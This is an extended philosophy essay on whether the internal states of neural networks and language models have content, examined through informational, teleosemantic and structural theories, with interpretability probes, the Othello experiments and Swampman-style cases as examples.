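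Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected instead that a well-placed electrode could cause almost any brain state, and that its power to do so doesn't depend on dogs. This would be unusual in a brain, but researchers routinely set activations in networks by hand, so hardly any network state would satisfy the second condition. Fodor offered the conditions only as sufficient for content, so a state that fails them might still have content from some other source.

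Other critics ask why foxes should trigger the brain state only because dogs do. The natural explanation, that people mistake foxes for dogs, assumes that the state already means "dog". Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, doubts that any existing informational or teleological theory picks out content as fine-grained as we usually assume it to be.

### What a probe measures

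Interpretability researchers mostly don't cite Dretske, but their probes put an informational theory into practice, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out. Harding shows how much information a successful probe guarantees. If Z is the property, h the activations and L the probe's average cross-entropy loss (a penalty for confident wrong predictions), then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

If half the sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the entropy of grammatical number, H(Z), is 1 bit. If a probe then predicts grammatical number with a loss of 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about it.

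The disjunction problem applies directly to probes. If an engineer used the original 1,000 photos to train one probe for "dog" and another for "collar", the two probes would be identical, because both labels apply to the same 500 photos. Whether the probe counts as wrong about a collared cat would then depend on which label the engineer had in mind.

The distance problem applies too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, the activations of models such as BERT, an early Google language model, contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. So if carrying information were enough for representation, the sentence in the computer's memory would represent everything the activations do, even before the model processed it. Many researchers use simple probes to avoid attributing to the model what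 the probe itself has learned. These probes help them find where information is easy to extract, but don't show what the activations represent.

Correlations are less trustworthy in bigger models. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and target properties grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many reported similarities between the internal states of different models disappeared.

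### Adding use

Probes test only the first of Harding's three criteria, Information. Harding tests the other two, Use and Misrepresentation, by intervening.

The test for use is a stricter version of the experiment that erased grammatical number. After the erasure, every plausible probe for number should become less certain, probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers, and the model's output should get worse in the expected way. For example, if a model gives "is" a probability of 99% after "the man with the children", erasing number should move "is" and "are" towards 50% each. A switch to "was" would suggest that the researchers had damaged something else.

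To test for misrepresentation, Harding instead proposes changing an activation and checking whether this corrects the model's error. Suppose BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because an activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers shift the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT now accepts the sentence, the activation had misrepresented the word.

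These tests improve on probing because a correlation that makes no difference to the output fails them. They also show why swapping in an activation from another input is weaker evidence of content than it looks. The swap corrects an error only if the network represented the other input correctly, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

The tests don't remove the disjunction problem, though. The researchers choose the property, the labels and the task, and Yetman thinks a general account of representation should avoid making content relative to a task. Harding concedes that the criteria do little to make content determinate. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention changes one without the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent.

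### The Othello board

The best-known test of these ideas uses Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of computer-generated games. They never gave it the rules or showed it the board, but almost every move it predicted was legal.

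They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Non-linear probes were wrong on about 2% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network's weights were random. Next they changed the activations until the probes classified one disc as the other colour, and looked at which moves the network now predicted.

For example, when Black opens a game at d3, the disc at d4 turns black, and White can then play c3, c5 or e3. If d4 were white instead, c3 would be illegal and d2, d6 and f4 would become legal. In tests of this kind, the network's predictions contained about 0.1 errors per board when judged by the altered position, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, such as the one here with d4 white.

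Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that simple linear probes work very well if they classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move ("mine"), so "black" had been the wrong label. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and the non-linear probes had combined the two. Because the turn changes after nearly every move, researchers could separate "black" from "mine", so this was only a case of underdetermination.

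Another possibility is that the network represents only which moves are legal. The interventions make this unlikely for the state of a single square. Changing the state for d4 adds and removes particular moves on this board but would affect different moves on another. We would expect this if the state represents the disc on d4 and later layers apply something like the rules. The "legal moves" interpretation is more plausible for the network's state as a whole. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello networks to output the whole board. Many of the boards the networks produced were wrong but allowed exactly the right next moves. Such a network may contain information about every disc but draw more readily on other information for a new task.

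A 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, found that the original kind of network works out the board with many narrow rules about particular squares and moves, rather than one general procedure. The network is less elegant than many people had hoped, but these rules could still produce states that represent discs.

The hardest rival to exclude is that a state represents "the moves so far are of the kind that leave d4 mine" instead of "d4 is mine". In every legal game, the two are either both true or both false. The impossible boards give some reason to prefer discs, since the altered states together describe a coherent arrangement of discs but no possible list of moves. But each state could still be about the moves, and the intervention could have made the states inconsistent with one another. The network's only contact with any board is through the list of moves, so this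 is another case of the distance problem, which the experiments don't resolve.

### Causal mediators

In a 2026 paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that neuroscientists overstate the benefits of positing representations in such explanations. Their targets include *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, by Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024). Krakauer and Ramsey think that we can often explain and predict just as much by calling a state a "causal mediator", meaning that it varies with a stimulus and passes on the stimulus's effects.

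One state of the Othello network varies with the owner of d4, and changing that state changes the predicted moves. Describing the state as representing a disc is useful because, together with the rules of Othello, the description predicts the effects of interventions nobody has tried. But a defender of causal mediators could make the same predictions by saying that the state affects the output as a disc at d4 would affect the legal moves. On this evidence, Krakauer and Ramsey seem right. They suggest a higher standard, on which it matters how later processing "consumes" the state. The Othello experiments partly meet this standard, since they show later layers combining the states of many squares, but they don't settle whether the states represent discs or lists of moves.

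### From dogs to text

For a language model trained only on text, the causal chain runs through people who saw dogs and wrote about them. Correlation is again strongest with the nearest link, which here is text. But words, unlike activations, already had a use before anyone trained the model. People today refer to Aristotle by a name passed down through a long chain of speakers, even if they know little about him.

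Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, extend this idea to machines. They imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her credit. She can't find the answer in the network's calculations, because the same design trained on other data could have predicted people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look to the network's causal history. Its designers trained it to match scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen make a similar case for language models, whose training text has a history of use by people in contact with the things they wrote about.

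Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this. They argue that words used on a particular occasion need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning, and that language models have no suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, so her intention, rather than the obvious interpretation, determines what "bat" meant.

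They allow that people sometimes borrow meanings. If Sita overhears the sentence and repeats that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her word means whatever the first speaker meant, even if she doesn't know which kind of bat it was. But a language model has learned from some speakers who meant the animal and others who meant the equipment, so it has no single earlier speaker to borrow from. They extend the point to all words, because a speaker's intentions also determine which community's conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English.

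This is persuasive for a model that produces the sentence about the boot with nothing before or after it. In a longer answer about car repairs, the model's activations and the words that follow may distinguish the two meanings. It is debatable whether that amounts to an intention, but it could help settle the meaning as an intention would. The general conclusion is less convincing, because a photocopy of a page about Aristotle is about Aristotle even though the photocopier intends nothing.

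Although language models compose new sentences, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, quoted in Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), hold that these sentences have a derivative meaning, because models copy individual tokens from the training data and assemble them in ways that are sensitive to what made that text intelligible. Inherited reference therefore looks plausible for "Aristotle" or "jadeite", where speakers agree on the referent, but less so for the pronouns in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", which could refer to either woman.

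### From words to activations

Suppose the word "dog" in a model's output does refer to dogs. A direction inside the model that makes this word more likely might represent dogs, text about dogs, or just the word. If the direction is also active for "hound" and the French "chien", we can rule out the English word. But for a model that has only received text, dogs and text about dogs are as hard to separate as discs and lists of moves.

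The reference of the words a direction helps to produce may not be enough to fix what the direction represents. A direction that makes "dog" more likely may also make "leash", "bark" and "vet" more likely, and these words refer to different things. Harding mentions a proposal by Ellie Pavlick that combines a state's role inside the model with a causal theory of reference. On such a view, what the words refer to determines only part of the state's content, and the rest has to come from how the model uses the state.

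Lucie runs into the same difficulty. She points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit that produced the number 13,483 for her case, and asks what that number means. The final score can inherit its meaning from the assessors, who used such scores before the network existed. But nobody had used the neuron's number to say anything about credit, so it has no earlier meaning to inherit.

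## Can training history fix what a state represents?

The neuron in the middle of SmartCredit has no earlier meaning to inherit, but training gave its weights their present values because those values helped the network match the assessors' scores. *Teleosemantic* theories hold that a state's content depends on this kind of history. Their main attraction is that they appeal to functions, which a thing can have and still fail to perform. A function would give the collar unit a standard of correctness that correlations alone don't provide.

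### What hearts are for

Most teleosemanticists say that a thing's function is the effect that explains why things of its kind exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, so it is malfunctioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* stresses that this norm is only descriptive. It is based on what past hearts did that kept hearts in existence, and doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything.

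The simplest account of content is that a state represents whatever it was selected for tracking. Philosophers disagree about which part of the state's history matters.

In Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, a state's content depends on its *consumer*, the system that uses the state. When a beaver splashes its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if many splashes are false alarms. David Papineau's similar theory, published the same year, starts with desires. A desire is for food because selection favoured such desires for getting people fed. If that desire and a belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief's content is what must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire, namely that there is food in the fridge.

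Karen Neander focuses instead on the *producer*, the system that makes the state. On her account, the state represents what the producer was selected for responding to. If part of the visual system evolved to enter a certain state in response to red things, that state represents red.

Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from "task functions". These are outcomes that a system reliably brings about in varied circumstances, and that natural selection, learning from feedback or the system's own survival has stabilised. Shea also allows a designer's intention to establish a task function. On his account, a state's content is whatever helps to explain how the system achieves the outcome. This suits neural networks because they learn from feedback, even though they don't reproduce.

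### The frog's mistake

A frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves across its field of view. In a pond such things are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. Its visual state might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if the state represents a fly or food, but not if it represents a small dark moving thing.

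Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle what a state represents. If flies and small dark moving specks always occurred together in the frog's pond, no frog ever did better by tracking one rather than the other. Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* proves a more general result, which holds even if some specks aren't flies. Suppose a frog snaps at 100 specks, of which 90 are flies that add 10 units of fitness each and 10 are bits of grit that reduce it by 1 unit each. If we call the frog's visual state a fly detector, it has 90 hits that add 900 units and 10 false alarms that subtract 10, for a total of 890. If we call it a speck detector, it has 100 hits worth 8.9 units on average, which is again 890. The totals match because both descriptions count the effects of the same 100 snaps.

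The standard reply to Fodor is that selection is causal, so it can separate two properties that always occur together, such as the heart's pumping and its thumping. This is right and rules out many candidates, but it doesn't help with the frog, because responding to small dark moving things was how frogs got food. Neander compares the frog's case to that of a gene that changed the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, which improved its oxygen uptake and so let it climb to richer pasture. Every step contributed to the gene's success, just as both the speck's appearance and its food value contributed to the frog's.

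### Four ways to choose

Neander argues that the frog's visual state represents a small, dark, moving speck, because a frog's visual system can't detect nutrients and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. But frogs also respond to patterns of light on the retina, which are even closer to the visual state in the causal chain. Neander answers that frogs respond to the speck by responding to the light, and not the other way round, so the state represents the speck. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports that many philosophers think this answer fails.

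Millikan chooses food, because only food enabled the frog's prey-catching system to do its job. This makes the light an unlikely candidate, since light doesn't feed frogs, but it could also make the content absurdly specific. Neander gives the example of a male hoverfly chasing a female. Past chases led to offspring only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. So on Millikan's theory, the male seems to misrepresent the female if a bat is about to eat her.

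Paul Pietroski devised a case on which the two theories clearly disagree. The kimu are imaginary creatures that enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators in the valley. Neander's theory says that their visual state represents red. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, it represents that there are fewer predators in that direction, even though a kimu would walk up to a predator standing beside a red flag.

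Martínez thinks a state represents the whole cluster of properties that a mechanism keeps together, and that it is a mistake to pick just one of them. In his example, a creature grabs orange, round things, most of which are nutritious peaches. These three properties keep occurring together because peach trees produce more peaches, so he takes the creature's state to represent peaches. The mechanism has to be the smallest one that keeps the properties together. Otherwise, if the Earth were a single self-regulating system, the content would include its iron core.

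Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* objects that this method doesn't exclude the light on the creature's retina as the content, and that some things we represent, such as red, may not be clusters. It combines the two approaches, with neurons that help dragonflies catch mosquitoes as the example. Millikan's appeal to consumers, the systems that use the state, excludes the light. The content is then the remaining property that best explains why the others occur together. On this account, the neurons represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito explains why the target is small and nutritious, whereas being small doesn't explain why it is a mosquito.

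This is the most attractive of the four remedies because it gives sensible answers without tying content to a theory of natural kinds. But it works only if there are objective facts about which explanation is best. Artiga accepts that there are, and points out that the theory of functions already relies on explanations. However, determining which of several good explanations is best requires more than determining whether something explains a trait at all.

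### Several contents at once

Bergman proposes that we stop looking for a single answer. Philosophers disagree about what the frog's state represents and about how to work that out. Bergman thinks the best explanation for this disagreement is that the content is indeterminate. Philosophers could also disagree because they use "content" to mean different things, but Bergman can accept this. In Bergman's view, the frog's state has several contents, each with its own standard of correctness. A pellet meets the standard for small dark moving things but not the one for food.

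The indeterminacy in what the frog represents is far milder than in Kripke's problem, where no future use of a word is ruled out. The frog's state might represent a fly or a speck, but nobody thinks it represents a distant helicopter. If a frog could understand language, it would still know where to aim its tongue after hearing a sentence that was indeterminate between "fly over there" and "speck over there".

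Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes some drawbacks of accepting indeterminacy. Correctness comes in degrees and depends on the respect considered, so it can't simply be truth if truth is all or nothing. To exclude grue-like candidates, such as "insect before a certain date or pellet after it", Bergman relies on a distinction between natural and artificial resemblances, much as Lewis relied on eligibility. Teleosemantics doesn't supply this distinction.

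The proposal is persuasive in the case of frogs. We know what causes the frog's state, what the frog needs and how the two were connected in its ancestors' lives. It is hard to see how discovering anything more would settle which of these facts should be called "content".

### The collar unit's history

We can now ask what training favoured the collar unit for. Dogs and collars always occurred together in the original 1,000 photos but, as with the heart, we can still ask which features caused the unit's activity. The engineers could paint out the collars in the training photos and see how much the unit's activity falls, then do the same for the muzzles. If they had saved copies of the network during training, they could repeat this at each stage. Suppose they find that the unit's activity depended mostly on collars throughout training.

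They would then be in the same position as the philosophers with the frog. The unit reduced errors by responding to collars, which worked because the photos with collars were the ones that showed dogs. Neander's theory favours "collar", or the pixel pattern that collars produce. Millikan's favours whatever had to be true for the later layers to succeed, which was that the photo showed a dog, or perhaps only that "dog" was the correct label. Artiga's remedy favours "dog", since being a dog explains the fur, the label and, together with having an owner, the collar. If the unit responds to a cat wearing a collar, it therefore makes an error on Millikan's and Artiga's accounts, but perhaps not on Neander's.

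A more varied training set would change this. Suppose the engineers add 250 dogs without collars and 250 cats with them, then retrain the network. A classifier that responds only to collars gets 500 of the 1,500 photos wrong, so training will push the unit away from collars if it can. If the unit ends up active on nearly all the dogs and hardly any of the cats, "collar" is no longer a serious candidate for what it represents, because tracking collars no longer explains its success.

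The distance problem remains because the unit still detects dogs through patterns of pixels. Dretske once suggested that a learner can represent a distant thing, rather than the signals from it, if it can learn to use an unlimited number of new signals from that thing. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list of signals is finite. A classifier stops learning when engineers stop training it, so a long disjunction of pixel patterns fits the unit's history as well as "dog" does.

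More photos won't distinguish "dog" from "what the annotators call a dog" either, as long as the annotators are always right. If they mislabel 30 wolves as dogs, training favours the wrong content, because a unit that tracks dogs perfectly is penalised on all 30 wolves and a unit that tracks the annotators' habits isn't. More varied photos therefore narrow the range of possible contents near the pixels, but for more abstract contents, the standard of correctness is still whatever the training process rewarded.

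### What does the selecting?

In evolution, variants compete and some leave more descendants. In the usual kind of training there is only one network, and gradient descent adjusts each weight w by the rule

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes, and η is a small step size. If raising a weight of 0.50 by 0.01 would lower the loss by 0.002, the slope is −0.2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.52.

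Nothing reproduces in training, but Justin Garson has argued that selection doesn't require reproduction, as long as some things persist because of what they do. After an update, a weight has its new value because that value lowers the loss. This is close to Larry Wright's formula that X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z. The formula is too broad by itself. A man holding an electrified pole can't let go because his grip conducts current through him, but conducting current isn't the function of his grip. In training, unlike in this case, the loss function provides a standard by which some results count as better than others.

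Training need not give every part of a network a function. Some weights hardly change from their random starting values, and some units are by-products of useful changes elsewhere, much as the heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood. To show that a unit has a function, engineers would need evidence that its effect on the loss helped to shape it during training, and its role in the finished network isn't enough to show this.

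The designers' intentions provide a rival standard for what counts as an error. The engineers wanted a dog detector, so by that standard the response to the collared cat is an error, whatever the loss function rewarded. Intentions often give artefacts their functions. But a theory meant to explain how anything comes to have content can't start from intentions, because they already have content. The engineers also had no intentions for this particular unit.

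Use after training may matter too. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a function. Suppose a pet shop keeps the original classifier because it is good at picking out photos of collars. On this view, the classifier may now be for finding collars, even though its weights are the same. That seems acceptable for the classifier as a whole, since tools often change their purpose, but it is much less plausible that the shop's decision changes what each unit represents.

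If the loss sets the standard, which seems the most defensible view for internal states, the answer depends on what the loss measured. Language models go through several kinds of training, and philosophers have reached different conclusions about them.

### What word embeddings are about

A *word embedding* is a list of numbers that a language-processing system uses in place of a word. Umeå University's talk abstract *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* describes the 2013 algorithm Word2Vec as one of the first widely used methods for producing embeddings. One version predicts the words around a given word in a text. Given "dog", it should assign a high probability to "leash" and a low one to "parliament". Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions are good, and words used in similar ways end up with similar lists.

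In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's and concludes that embeddings describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. The embedding for "dog" would then describe the words that tend to appear near "dog" rather than dogs themselves. This seems right for Word2Vec, because its training scores predictions only against the text. If every writer in the training text had said that dogs lay eggs, an embedding that made "egg" more likely near "dog" would have lowered the loss. Dogs affect the embedding only by influencing what people wrote.

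Mallory also classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's name for states that describe and direct at once. The beaver's splash both signals danger and directs other beavers to dive. An embedding might likewise both record a word's usual neighbours and direct the system to predict them. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if teleosemanticists classify simple representations this way, their theory implies that all representations are pushmi-pullyu. In that case the label would not distinguish embeddings from other representations, though Mallory's claim about what embeddings describe would be unaffected.

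### Raters and the world

A chatbot has a longer training history than Word2Vec. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether its internal states can be about anything except language. They adapt a question that Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 about older AI systems. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters and find another, but can't learn what any of them refers to. A language model computes with lists of numbers instead of symbols, but it too seems able to connect words only to other words.

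In a later post on the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and it must have been selected because carrying that information helped the system. They think a text-only model meets the first condition through its training text, much as we learn about quarks and ancient cities from books. Unlike us, though, the model depends on such sources for everything.

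Their main case for selection is that post-training rewards factual accuracy. Suppose a model sometimes gives Sydney and sometimes Canberra as the capital of Australia, and raters prefer Canberra. Training then strengthens whatever inside the model led to "Canberra". That answer succeeded because Canberra is the capital, so the states that produced it may have the function of carrying information about Australia.

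This works best for states that post-training creates or strengthens. Many of a model's states come from pre-training, and post-training may not change them. Biologists can say that selection maintains the heart even when selection no longer improves it, because it keeps removing harmful mutations. To say the same of a state in a model, we would need to know that an update that damaged the state would have raised the loss, so that further training would have tended to repair it.

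Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training. They think it is enough in formal domains such as board games, where a network may track the board because this helps it predict the next move. Their suggestion helps with the question the Othello experiments left open, whether a state represents the disc on d4 or the kind of move list that leaves the disc there. Later layers use the state to predict legal moves, which depend only on the board and whose turn it is. Those layers therefore needed the disc's position, and the move list mattered only as a way to determine it. On a consumer-based theory, this is a good reason to say that the state represents the disc, though a follower of Neander could still say that it represents the moves.

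Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training involves real selection but argues that it selects for acceptable language. Frogs that misjudge flies go hungry, so the world directly shaped how frogs evolved. Raters do care about facts, but they score a model's text by comparing it with their own beliefs. On this account, the model's connection to the world is derived from the raters' connection to it.

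A state can represent something even when someone else sets the standard for getting it right. A sniffer dog's trainer decides when to reward it, and the dog gains nothing from the explosives themselves, yet its alert is about explosives if anything is. Cojocariu could reply that the dog directly smells the explosives, whereas a text-only model has no contact with the things its words describe. A fly controls a frog's visual state from moment to moment, but fires influenced the model only through the people who wrote its training text. Cojocariu insists that this indirect history isn't the ongoing connection that teleosemantics relies on.

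Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their words gradually adapt to dust storms and low gravity, while the model goes on advising people to step outside for fresh air. The case shows that the model's states don't change with its surroundings, but not that they were never about anything. Someone who hasn't heard that a café has closed still has a false belief about that café. Cojocariu also says that no one would think a photograph of a cat refers to the cat. Photographs may not refer, but they can still be of particular things, as Stampe's photo of Judy was of Judy and not of her twin.

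The objection is stronger when it concerns which content a model's states have. If raters share a false belief, training rewards the model for repeating it, just as the classifier's training rewarded it for labeling 30 wolves as dogs. "What raters will accept" then explains the model's success better than "what is true". Where raters are always right, both candidate contents fit the training history equally well. Developers can reduce the problem by having raters check claims against sources, since the reward then depends less on what the raters already believe.

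Some newer systems learn from more than people's judgements of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of bodily movement, so that some internal states persist because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. They don't think a camera or a body is enough by itself, because an image model could still represent only patterns of pixels. Cojocariu agrees about cameras but requires a history of encounters that matter to the learner, not just a suitable reward. That condition comes from a theory of experience, and neither Millikan's nor Neander's account of functions includes it.

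Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models have content about the world, but they suggest that this content could be partly or wholly "alien", since training needn't favour the distinctions that people draw. For example, a state might track a mixture of a question's topic, difficulty and tone because that mixture helped predict answers, and English may have no word for what the state represents.

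### Swampman's weights

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that a chance collision of particles produces an exact duplicate of himself, known as Swampman. Swampman talks and jokes just as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But no selection or learning produced Swampman's brain, so teleosemantics implies that its states represent nothing.

Many people find this incredible. Millikan and Neander reply that their theories are about what representation really is, and that appearances can mislead us, just as a liquid that looked and tasted exactly like water wouldn't be water if it wasn't H₂O. Dretske adds an example in which a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of an old car, and the copy's fuel gauge doesn't move. Nothing in the gauge's history gave it a function, so it isn't broken, though we might want to call it that.

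Cases like Swampman come up in practice with networks, and copying is the easiest to settle. In the original story, Swampman can't be made by copying Davidson, because a copy would be connected to Davidson's past. When a company copies a model's weights to 1,000 machines, each copy has those weights because they lowered the loss during training, so each inherits the functions of the original.

Engineers also edit weights by hand. Suppose someone changes a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. No training favoured this change, but the edited state belongs to a family of states that the model uses for the locations of landmarks, and training shaped how later layers use that family. Interpreted in the same way as the rest of the family, the new state falsely represents the tower as being in Rome. Millikan treats new products of old mechanisms similarly. An octopus may produce a skin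 pattern that no octopus has produced before, and the pattern is still camouflage because the mechanism that produced it has the function of camouflaging the octopus. This also explains how a network's activations could have content on prompts that never came up in training.

Training history is harder to apply to merged models. Engineers sometimes take two models developed from the same base model and average their weights. Where a unit does the same job in both, the merged unit plausibly keeps that job. But if further training turned the unit into a dog detector in one model and a collar detector in the other, the merged unit has both histories, and training never selected its averaged weights. If the engineers test several mixtures and keep the best, the whole model has a history of selection, but we still can't tell from that history which of the two jobs the unit has.

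A real Swampman is possible if the network is small enough. Consider a network for XOR with two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(a·x1 + b·x2), h2 = ReLU(c·x1 + d·x2), y = e·h1 + f·h2.

It outputs "true" if y is more than 0.5. Suppose an engineer tosses a coin to set each of the six weights to 1 or −1. Exactly two of the 64 possible results compute XOR, so each attempt has a 1 in 32 chance of success. If the first attempt succeeds, the network is like Swampman, because it computes XOR by luck. Another engineer, who repeats the process until a network works and then keeps that one, has selected it for computing XOR. The two networks could have identical weights, but on a teleosemantic theory only the selected network's states have functions, so only that network can represent anything.

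In the forum discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant is happy to ascribe meaning to Swampman's thoughts because we can understand them well as products of optimisation for matching the world. Another replies that this abandons teleosemantics, since the meaning would no longer come from a process Swampman actually underwent. The reply is correct, and it shows a drawback of the theory for interpretability researchers, because the history it relies on makes no difference to prediction. The same description of h1 and h2 would predict both XOR networks equally well under every intervention. The difference in history matters only when we ask whether an output is a mistake. If a faulty chip makes the selected network answer "true" to two true inputs, the network has failed to do what it was selected to do. The same answer from the lucky network would not be a mistake unless someone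 had already begun keeping that network for its answers.

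## Can internal structure fix what a state represents?

The lucky XOR network and the selected one have the same weights but different histories. Structural theories of content start from the pattern of relations among a network's internal states, which is the same in both. On these theories, a state represents something because the state's place in that pattern matches the thing's place among other things in the world.

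### Maps, mazes and state spaces

The usual model is a map. The dots on a map look nothing like cities, but someone can use them to travel from Paris to Berlin because the distances between the dots match the distances between the cities. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie call this second-order resemblance, because the relations among the vehicles (here, the dots) resemble the relations among the things represented, even if the two have nothing else in common.

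Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives a definition that comes from Shea. There is a *structural correspondence* between a relation V on some vehicles and a relation H on some entities if a function f maps the vehicles onto the entities and, for every pair of vehicles,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ⇔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On a map with a scale of 1 cm to 100 km, V could be "less than 6 cm apart" and H "less than 600 km apart". The dots for Berlin and Vienna are about 5 cm apart and the cities about 520 km apart, so V holds between the dots and H holds between the cities. The dots for Paris and Berlin are nearly 9 cm apart and the cities about 880 km apart, so neither relation holds.

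Robert Cummins shows how such a match could guide behaviour. He imagines a toy car that contains a card with a slot in it. As the car rolls forward, its wheels pull the card past a pin, and the slot pushes the pin left or right, which steers the car. With the right card, the car gets through a maze without sensing the walls. With the same card in a different maze, the car crashes. For Cummins, the card still represents the maze it matches, and the mistake is applying it to another. This allows for misrepresentation, but something other than the match must then determine which maze the card is meant for.

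Paul Churchland applied the idea to neural networks. Each possible pattern of activation in a layer of n units is a point in an n-dimensional *state space*. Churchland held that a point's content depends on its position relative to other points. Two networks with different numbers of units can therefore share a concept if their points have the same arrangement. In language models, for instance, the points for "country", "town" and "city" tend to lie close together, some distance from those for "income", "payment" and "costs".

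Sometimes a single dimension is enough. Corey Maley calls a representation analogue if some magnitude of its vehicle varies with the quantity it represents, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. Similarly, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models' activations for historical events lie along one direction in roughly the order the events happened.

### The kettle and the corridor

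Structural correspondences are easy to find, as the mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 in the argument that anticipated Putnam's. Newman was arguing against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions.

A rat's brain contains *place cells*, each of which is active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other. Suppose a corridor has a nest, a lamp, a drain and a bowl in a row, and four cells, c1 to c4, correspond to them in that order. Let V be the relation of activating each other. V holds between c1 and c2, c2 and c3, and c3 and c4, so it matches the relation "is next to" among the four places.

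Suppose a kettle, a spoon, a lemon and a radio are scattered around a kitchen. Let H* be the relation that holds only between the kettle and the spoon, the spoon and the lemon, and the lemon and the radio. If we map c1 to the kettle, c2 to the spoon, c3 to the lemon and c4 to the radio, then H* holds between two objects exactly when V holds between their cells. The cells therefore correspond to these four objects just as well as to the corridor.

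We can do the same with any other four objects, so we learn only that there are four objects from the claim that some relation among them matches the structure of the cells. Newman concluded that if we knew only the structure of the outside world, we would know hardly anything about it except how many things it contains.

One reply is that only natural relations count. Nearness is a natural relation and H* is an arbitrary list, so this excludes the kitchen, much as Lewis's appeal to naturalness excluded jumbled referents. But any other corridor with four places in a row would still match the cells. The reply may also exclude relations we want to allow. "Is the capital of" depends on what governments decide and doesn't seem especially natural, but a language model might well represent it.

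A more popular reply is that only correspondences the system *exploits* count. Shea requires that the system's processing respond systematically to the relation among the vehicles, and that the matching relation in the world matter to the system's tasks. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, for example, and we could surely map their hues onto something, but that mapping wouldn't count because nothing in the brain responds to the hues.

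The place cells seem to meet both conditions. When a rat rests, its place cells become active in sequences that correspond to routes, and in several models of navigation the rat plans by choosing the shortest sequence. Cells that activate each other correspond to places that are close together, so the shortest sequence gives a short route to food. The nearness of the places helps explain how the rat succeeds, while the kettle and the spoon are irrelevant to its success.

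Artiga objects that a loose notion of exploitation still lets in far too much. Some crickets have a cell that is active when they hear a bat's ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The relation between the cell's two states then matches the relation between the two sounds, and the cricket escapes bats because the cell is on at the right times. In a loose sense the cricket exploits the match, so a simple detector counts as a map. On a stricter reading, the system has to use the relation itself, as a traveller uses the distance between two dots on a map. The cricket never compares "on" with "off", so its cell no longer counts. Artiga thinks the stricter reading picks out a narrower class of mechanisms, but suspects that most of the explanation then comes from the extra conditions.

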